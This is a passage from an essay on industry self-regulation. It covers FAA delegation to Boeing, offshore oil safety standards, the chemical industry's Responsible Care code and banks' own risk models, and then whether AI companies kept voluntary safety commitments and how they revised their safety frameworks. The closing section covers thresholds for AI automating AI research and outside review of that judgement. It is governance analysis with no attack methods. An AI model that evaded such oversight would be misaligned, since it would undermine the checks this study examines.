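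In September 2025 the FAA decided to return some of this authority to Boeing. Earlier that month, it had proposed fining the company $3.1 million for safety violations from the period around the door-plug accident. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed an ODA member to sign off on a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the member had found that it did not meet the standards. The member had done the job properly, but representatives still faced the pressure they had reported in 2016.

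The trial began on September 29. The FAA (2025) had announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) reported that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. It restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20.

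Alternating weeks was a sensible design because both sides dealt with aircraft from the same factories over the same months. If the FAA had compared 2026 with 2024 instead, improvements in Boeing's factories could have made the company's certifiers look better than they were. The FAA also argues that handing over the certificates lets its inspectors spend more time earlier in production. Inspectors would have had a chance of finding the missing bolts at that stage.

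However, we can infer little from this result about the kind of delegation that failed with MCAS. The trial covered finished aircraft, and a certifier at this stage takes the approved design as given. An aircraft can match that design exactly and still depend on one sensor. If a design had such a flaw, every aircraft built to it would have the flaw too, so the findings would be similar in both sets of weeks.

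Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing their certificates, and in which weeks Boeing was issuing them. Because it wanted its authority back, it had good reason to assign its best people to the work and not interfere with them. Its good behaviour during the trial is therefore a weaker guide to what it will do once the comparison has ended and a delivery is late. The FAA will continue its inspections and audits, which may catch a decline, but it will no longer have its own certificates to compare with Boeing's.

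The findings may also reveal little about the certifiers. An aircraft takes much longer than a week to build, so its quality depends mostly on work done before anyone knew who would sign the certificate. Similar findings might mean that Boeing's staff were as careful as the FAA's, or only that the aircraft certified in both sets of weeks were equally well built. The FAA's announcement gave no counts of defects or aircraft that would help distinguish between these explanations.

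Eight months is also too short to compare how often each side misses a rare but dangerous defect. Suppose, for illustration, that each certified 200 aircraft, and that the FAA misses such a defect in 1 of every 1,000 aircraft and Boeing in 3 of every 1,000. There would be about a 45% chance (0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.997²⁰⁰) that neither missed any during the trial, so it could easily show no difference even though Boeing was three times as likely to miss one. Matching the FAA is not a very high standard either, since the agency certified the aircraft with the missing bolts.

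The FAA could test the delegation of design work by having its own engineers repeat a random sample of the checks made by Boeing's representatives, without telling the company in advance which ones. This would take far fewer people than the 10,000 extra employees the FAA said it would need to do all the delegated work itself. But the engineers would have to understand new systems well enough to notice what Boeing had left out, and the FAA had too few such engineers when it certified the MAX.

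## Standards written by industry in oil, chemicals and banking

In January 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill identified aviation as one of the industries that managed danger better than oil companies did. In *Changing Business as Usual*, it described the FAA's use of engineers on Boeing's payroll as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts", months before Boeing launched the 737 MAX.

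A system can seem to work well until it fails, so the Boeing case alone can't show how often reliance on industry goes wrong. Oil, chemicals and banking provide other kinds of evidence. For oil, there is a 20-year record of a rule that the government kept postponing, and for chemicals and banking, there is data on thousands of plants and on individual loans.

### The offshore safety rule that took 20 years

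The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had about 1,600 employees. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, they leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and regulated drilling. The MMS relied heavily on the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, for technical standards. API's experts wrote "recommended practices", and the Interior Department, which included the MMS, often adopted them as regulations.

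In July 1991 the MMS proposed that oil companies have a safety management programme, with written procedures, training, accident investigations and plans for correcting problems. This was broader than rules about equipment, and close to what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. API asked the MMS to wait while API developed its own standard, according to the commission's report, as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. The MMS agreed, and its staff helped to write the standard.

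API published the result, Recommended Practice 75, in May 1993. The MMS said it "generally captured the agency's perception" of what a programme should contain, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government New slant on safety*. But the first edition did not cover drilling rigs. It was also worded as advice, using "should" rather than "shall", and the MMS only asked companies to adopt it.

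The MMS then said it would monitor for two years how many companies set up safety programmes voluntarily. According to the Chemical Safety Board's report on the Macondo well blowout (*Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4*, 2016), the MMS and API surveyed companies together in 1995 and 1996 and found them "well on their way" to having programmes. The MMS put off deciding whether to make the programmes compulsory, and did not return to the question until 2006.

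By then the MMS had studied 310 offshore incidents, in which 13 people died and 97 were injured. It linked most of them to failures in four areas that Recommended Practice 75 already covered: analysing hazards, managing changes, keeping equipment sound and following operating procedures. It suggested making these four parts of the practice compulsory.

At a workshop in September 2009, the Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group that included BP, objected to the proposal and compared it to a hurricane: "Both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from!" The group argued that voluntary programmes were working, that the industry's safety record was improving and that record-keeping doesn't keep anyone safe.

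API gave a more careful defence a week after the Deepwater Horizon exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. In *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, Van Ryan (2010), writing for API, denied that the industry had tried to stop new safety rules. She said API supported effective safety management but feared that the MMS's version would be counterproductive because it adopted only parts of Recommended Practice 75.

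This argument has some merit, since a company that must document four elements may neglect the others. But API could have asked the government to make the whole practice compulsory. Instead, the commission found that API had "steadfastly resisted" a compulsory system since early in the previous decade, although many companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico already worked under such systems in the North Sea and Canada.

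The commission concluded that API could not be a reliable source of drilling safety standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told it that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every operator could easily reach. This can happen without bad faith, because a trade association needs its members' support and its weakest members have the most to lose from a demanding standard. When the Interior Department copied such a standard into its regulations, those members in effect set the legal minimum for every operator.

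Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas can leak into the well. Halliburton, which cemented the Macondo well, had prepared a cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming that the cement was stable.

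The industry's claim about its improving record also depended on what it counted, because a company can reduce falls and sprains for years without learning whether its wells are safe. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period in which an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers there had measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries and had paid too little attention to the rare failures that cause explosions.

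A better comparison is between countries. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and company culture. The comparison doesn't separate the two, so it can't show how much a compulsory safety programme would have achieved.

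### What became compulsory afterwards

The Interior Department abolished the MMS on June 18, 2010, and gave its work to a new bureau, BOEMRE, which published its final rule on safety management on October 15. According to the bureau's *SEMS Fact Sheet*, the rule made the practices in Recommended Practice 75 mandatory for all oil and gas operations in federal waters. The bureau also pointed out that the government had proposed the rule before the explosion, so the disaster cannot be the only reason for it.

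API's text thus became law, along with its weaknesses. The Chemical Safety Board noted in 2016 that API had not updated the text since 2004. It requires a company to reduce "unacceptable" risks but lets the company decide which ones those are, so an official who thinks a company has done too little has no standard to hold it to. BP's assessment of risks at Macondo covered problems such as a stuck pipe but not a blowout, and a company could probably have made the same choice under the new rule.

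Britain had changed its system more thoroughly after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A British operator must write a "safety case" that identifies the major hazards and shows how the company will reduce them. The law usually requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which gives the regulator grounds to reject a weak plan. The commission recommended something similar for deep wells and other high-risk areas in the United States. Five years later, the Chemical Safety Board found that US rules still lacked such a goal for reducing risk, and that the regulator's audits and inspections were inadequate.

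### Whether the oil industry captured its regulator

After the spill, a columnist in the Wall Street Journal called the MMS a "rubber stamp for BP" and a striking example of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss quote this as the kind of plausible claim that few people have tested.

The postponed safety rule fits the three-part test fairly well. In 1991 the MMS said what it thought would make drilling safer. It then moved from considering a compulsory programme to requesting a voluntary one, and API had openly asked it to wait. The evidence of what the industry did to change policy was much weaker for the approval of MCAS at Boeing.

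But the MMS gave up a proposal, not an existing rule, and it may have thought that API's standard would achieve the same thing sooner. That would explain the lack of a rule in the first few years better than in the next ten. By 2006 the MMS had evidence that companies were failing at things the standard recommended, but it still had no final rule when the well blew out.

Christopher Carrigan objects that voters and legislators, as well as the industry, pushed the MMS toward production. In *Reform in Real Time*, he describes how public and political opinion shifted over a long period before the spill, toward producing oil and gas and away from safety and the environment.

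This is a good explanation of the agency's general outlook and of why Congress did not press it harder. It explains the safety rule less well, because few voters can have had an opinion on whether Recommended Practice 75 should be compulsory. On technical questions like that, the industry had little competition for officials' attention. Political demand for oil and industry pressure could also have reinforced each other, and the test doesn't require the industry to be the only cause.

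Carrigan found that the spill changed public attitudes only temporarily, and later events fit this finding. After abolishing the MMS, the Interior Department eventually put leasing and safety in separate bureaus, but *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that it merged them again in July 2026. Democrats and environmentalists complained that the merger reversed key reforms made after the spill. The following month, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Matt Giacona, the official in charge of offshore leasing, was about to leave for Halliburton. Neither event proves that the industry brought about the merger, but an agency that again has to both promote drilling and police it will face the same conflicting pressures as the MMS.

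### A chemical industry code without penalties

The chemical industry's voluntary code was easier to evaluate, because the government was already collecting data on companies' emissions. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

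The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It specified what companies had to do, but set no targets for the results. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never had.

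*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The 130 to 160 member companies were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Federal law required each plant to report its toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

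Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were large companies and well-known ones. After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, by a difference of 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' annual improvement. The difference was statistically significant, but not when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this method had few changes in membership to compare. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better than non-members.

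King and Lenox also compared the period with the three years before the programme. Non-members' annual rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by about 2. This time the difference remained significant under the stricter method. They suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined.

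A weak performer can hide behind such a code. Suppose one company spends heavily on cutting emissions and another spends almost nothing. Before the code exists, each has to explain itself to its neighbours and customers, and the second company's vague answers may reveal how little it is doing. Once both have joined, each can say that it follows the same principles. The second company now shares in the first one's good reputation, and the first gets less credit for its spending. After an accident, membership also helps a company argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" and note that it works only while outsiders can't easily measure what each member does.

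The dirtier companies therefore had the most to gain from joining. The data fit this explanation, but they can't show why any company joined. Dirtier companies might also have wanted to learn from cleaner ones. King and Lenox also didn't find a rush of dirty companies joining in later years, which one might expect if the code mainly offered shelter.

Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse. The study did not measure accidents, which matter more than routine emissions for preventing another Bhopal. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were reducing theirs too.

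The programme lacked penalties partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. King and Lenox contrast it with the nuclear operators' institute, which had the backing of a public regulator. They suggest that a voluntary code needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as a government agency, independent certifiers or the press.

The industry later moved in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the study by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in reforming the programme. So publishing a code's poor results can help improve it.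 But King and Lenox could get those results only because a law had forced every plant to disclose its emissions, and they say that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

In banking, public officials wrote the rules, but the rules used numbers that the banks supplied. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually consider capital expensive and prefer to hold less of it.

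The amount of capital a bank must hold depends on each loan's "risk weight". Under the standard approach, regulators set the weights, and a loan to a company without a credit rating typically counts at 100% of its value. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on an alternative. A bank could estimate for itself how likely each borrower was to default and put the estimate into the committee's formula, if its national supervisor approved its model.

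Consider a loan of €100 million to a company, with a minimum capital requirement of 8% of the risk-weighted amount. If the loan has two and a half years to run and the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default, the 2004 formula gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
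| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |

If a loan's true probability of default is 1% and the bank estimates it at 0.5%, the bank needs about a quarter less capital for that loan. The €7.4 million of capital that should support €100 million of lending then supports about €133 million.

A supervisor would have trouble noticing that the bank's estimate is too low. Among 200 such loans, a true default rate of 1% means an average of two defaults a year, while the bank's estimate implies one. Even if defaults were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no more than one in a given year, so a single year's results could easily seem to confirm the bank's estimate.

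In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig looked for such underestimates at German banks, which began using their own models for this purpose in 2007. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks switched one group of loans at a time, leaving others under the standard approach. Behn and colleagues used records of individual loans to compare the two groups at the same bank in the same period. This is better than comparing banks that used models with banks that did not, because those banks differ in many other ways.

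Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, a large error when the estimate may be only 1% or 2%. Loans made under the banks' own models had lower risk weights than loans under the standard approach, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

An honest mistake could explain part of this. The financial crisis began soon after the change, and a model built on data from good years would predict too few defaults. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models. They would have had little reason to do so if they believed those loans were safer, so their loan officers apparently knew about risks that the banks left out of their reports to the supervisor. In the version of their study published in 2022, Behn and colleagues add that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it.

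Large banks gained the most because building an approved model is expensive, and most small German banks stayed with the standard approach. The large banks' capital requirements fell, and they took lending business from small banks. The rule therefore had the effects of both corrosive and entry-barrier capture. The study does not trace who lobbied for the rule, so it is evidence that banks exploited the rule, but not that they captured the regulators who wrote it.

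In December 2017 the Basel Committee limited what banks could gain from using their own models. The main change was an "output floor", under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The committee also set minimum values for some estimates, and stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses on loans to large companies and their own models for holdings of shares. The European Union began to phase in the floor in 2025.

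If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the example, and the standard weight was 100%, the floor would keep the required capital at €5.8 million or more per loan. A bank would then gain much less by claiming a default risk of 0.25%. The floor would hardly affect the bank that reports 0.5% when the true risk is 1%, because its requirement would rise only from €5.6 million to €5.8 million. The floor limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by underestimating risk, but it doesn't make the bank's estimates more accurate.

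### Who wrote the standard, who checked it and what a breach cost

| Case | Who wrote the standard | Who checked | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil safety programmes before the spill | API, with help from the MMS | Companies, in surveys by the MMS and API | Nothing, because the standard was voluntary |
| The same programmes after the spill | API, in a text the government made compulsory | The regulator, inadequately in the Chemical Safety Board's view | The company broke federal rules |
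| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The chemical companies' association | Each company | Expulsion in theory, but never in practice |
| Banks' own risk models | The Basel Committee wrote the formula and banks supplied the estimates | National supervisors | More capital or loss of the model's approval, if the supervisor noticed |

Who writes a standard seems to matter less than one might expect. Banks underreported their risks even under a formula that public officials wrote. API's authorship did lasting damage mainly because its text let each company decide which risks were acceptable, and officials who copied the text into law gave up the power to disagree with those decisions.

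Penalties matter more, but only when somebody can detect a breach. Chemical companies faced no real penalty for neglecting their code, even though anyone could look up their emissions. Banks could lose permission to use a model, but regulators could hardly tell a risk estimate that was too low from an accurate one until borrowers began to default. Similarly, the FAA had legal power over Boeing but did not know enough about MCAS to use that power.

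Boeing is therefore not an isolated case, although these examples can't show how common such failures are. People studied the 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon because they were disasters, and similar arrangements that worked attracted less attention. The chemical and banking studies are less affected by this bias because they compared many firms or loans over the same years. The problems they found were also less dramatic. The chemical industry's code did not speed up improvement, and banks' risk estimates were too low by up to a percentage point.

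An AI company that judges how dangerous its own model is resembles a bank estimating its own risk, but the company's estimate is harder to check. Borrowers default every year, so economists could eventually compare the banks' estimates with what happened. If an AI company says its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years without one would be little evidence that the estimate was right.

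## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

It is easier to check whether an AI company kept its promises than whether it judged the danger of its models correctly. Leading developers have made two main sets of voluntary commitments to governments, one to the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set is legally enforceable, so researchers and campaigners have done most of the checking.

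### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) describes the commitments as "brokered" by the Biden administration. The published text does not list its drafters, so it is unclear how much of the wording came from the companies.

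That text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. The companies promised to "red-team" their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They agreed to reward outsiders for finding flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two pledges were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

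Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. A company could therefore sign without changing anything about the models it was already selling.

In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments by 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

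Some of these promises are specific enough for anyone to check, such as publishing a framework by February 2025 or offering rewards for finding flaws. It is harder to say when a company has broken a vague promise, such as to "work toward information sharing" or to empower its safety teams.

Under the Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Oil companies had similar freedom under Recommended Practice 75, which let them decide which risks were unacceptable. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach, as long as they publicly explain why.

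### Scores for the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories. For example, they asked whether a company had set up rewards for reporting flaws in its AI, and whether any existing rewards for finding software bugs covered its AI systems. They used only information the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers each scored every company independently and agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

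The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| White House pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
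| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The score for labelling is misleading, because half the companies got full marks by default, as they didn't make audio or image models. Without the four questions on labelling, the overall average would be about 47%. Other scores were generous too. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

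Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies had not promised to publish evidence of their security. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero, perhaps because it didn't want to help thieves by describing its defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each security measure, at least one company had disclosed something. Some signatories hardly developed any models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

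Private work can't fulfil a pledge to publish reports, so not publishing is much closer to proof that a company broke this pledge. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had also promised to describe their red-teaming in these reports, which makes the low score for red-teaming harder to excuse. Some companies may not have owed a report, because they had released no model powerful enough to be covered.

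High scores are also hard to interpret, because companies may have done the same things without the pledges. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others, but they may have started with larger safety teams. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their study can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that didn't.

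### Who published the frameworks promised in Seoul

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise by the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. Six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

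The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a more recent count for nine leading companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. By June 3, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI) had not, and were almost 16 months late.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and its grades depend on the judgement of reviewers who mostly share its concerns. But whether a framework exists depends much less on judgement. Mistral objected to the index's overall approach in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), saying it penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the grades, but Mistral was already releasing open models when it promised to publish a framework.

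Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires frameworks from companies whose models pose systemic risks. Mistral may therefore have given officials a framework that the public has not seen. That would help the officials but would not fulfil the promise to publish one.

A company can also keep the promise by publishing a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with standards based on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The median score was 18%, and the frameworks' wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

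### Google's late safety report

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025, without a "model card", the document in which it usually reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had committed to disclosing such information under a G7 code of conduct and again in Seoul. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune reported that Google still had not published a model card.

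The first report came almost a month after the release, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The report did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them.

In August a group of British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Fortune (2025) reported that they also objected that the model card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute took part. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told TIME that the institute was among the groups that had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google had shared Gemini 2.5 with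 the institute only after releasing it.

Neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reporting on a new model. Google could therefore publish its safety report weeks after release without clearly breaking its word, although such a report is most useful before people start using the model. Even PauseAI says only that Google's delay broke the "spirit" of a Seoul commitment.

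The case that Google broke its commitments is stronger on outside testing. Signatories in Seoul promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help assess their models' risks. PauseAI says Google explicitly broke this promise by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Google gave part of the explanation about five months after the release, under pressure from lawmakers.

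### Whether the pledges delayed laws or prepared them

To judge whether the pledges contributed to corrosive capture, one has to look at what governments did after accepting them. A government might drop a stronger law because of a company's promises, which would weaken oversight even if the company kept them all. A legislature might also make terms that a company helped to write compulsory, even if the company had broken its promises.

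The Biden White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The administration also promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation, according to a fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

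President Biden signed the executive order on AI in October 2023, and Wang and colleagues count it among the measures that placed mandatory requirements on companies. President Trump later rescinded it, but the voluntary pledges remained. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had expected binding rules to take time, and its *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) suggested that the pledges might serve as a framework for later government action.

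Something like this happened with safety frameworks. Several companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to others. As Stelling and colleagues describe, the EU code now requires such frameworks, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish them. In California, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

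Laws have also turned some vague promises into specific requirements. OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information about risks. In 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

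There is some evidence of delay in Britain. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the promised access. In May, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). It answered a question about binding rules by pointing to new promises, a few weeks after the report that companies had not yet kept an earlier one.

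Congress has still not turned the White House pledges into law. In July 2026, Axios described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. But Congress is slow to regulate many things, so its inaction doesn't show that the pledges delayed legislation. Stronger evidence would be a bill that lost support because legislators thought the pledges made it unnecessary.

Evidence of this kind exists for offshore drilling, because the American Petroleum Institute (API) openly asked the regulator to hold off on its proposed rule. There is no comparable record of the White House giving up a proposed rule in return for the AI companies' signatures.

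At least for safety frameworks, then, there is better evidence that pledges prepare the way for laws than that they delay them. But pledges can also limit the laws based on them. If a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company runs less risk of punishment with a vague framework than with a precise one. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would violate SB 53. California may therefore find a vague framework as hard to enforce as API's text.

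### A broken promise is different from a captured regulator

The White House pledges do not meet Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture. The White House gave a refutable account of the public interest, that companies should test their models before release and publish the results. But accepting the pledges did not move policy away from that interest. The federal government had no such requirements for AI developers before the pledges, and it followed them with an executive order. Rescinding the order may have shifted policy in the industry's favour, but the pledges are not evidence that AI companies caused that shift.

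Britain is closer to a case of capture, because its government seemed satisfied with promises when asked about rules. Showing capture would still require evidence that ministers had been ready to regulate and that companies used the Seoul commitments to dissuade them. Even Wei and colleagues' looser definition would require evidence that industry influence caused the outcome.

Google at most broke a promise by publishing its report late. The Seoul commitments gave no regulator the power to demand the report, so the delay is a reason to doubt voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that anyone weakened a law or its enforcement.

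That can change once a promise has legal force. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may have broken California law as well as its own commitment. If state officials found a clear violation and ignored it because the company pressed them to, that would be corrosive capture. If they decided that the law or OpenAI's commitment was too vague to enforce, the problem would be the wording, and one would have to ask who had pushed for it.

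## How AI companies have revised their own safety frameworks

A company can rewrite its own safety framework instead of breaking it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Google DeepMind published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026.

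The fact that a company revised its safety framework matters less than which rules it changed, whether it tightened or loosened them, and how soon the old rules would have put it at a disadvantage. Revision isn't suspicious in itself, because leaving rules alone isn't always good. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, left its offshore safety standard unchanged for 12 years.

### How a framework works

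Safety frameworks require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes one such threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

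No test with a fixed pass mark can establish this, so Anthropic has to compare the current pace of progress with the pace it would otherwise have expected, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It then has to judge how much of the difference is due to AI and how much to extra staff or computing power.

The policy lists two sets of safeguards for this threshold. Anthropic plans to adopt the first set whatever other companies do. This set includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of how its models behave, and published risk reports that an outside expert reviews. The second set describes what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it on its own. Under this set, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and use them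 to cause a catastrophe, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse them. Anthropic thinks this would require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

People inside each company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision and then informed the board. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, a Preparedness team studied the risks and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders then decided, and the board could overrule them.

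On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research (quoted in Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

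In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, so an outside reviewer might have raised the alarm sooner. Anthropic and METR could therefore disagree by months about when a rule began to apply, even though METR had seen extensive private data.

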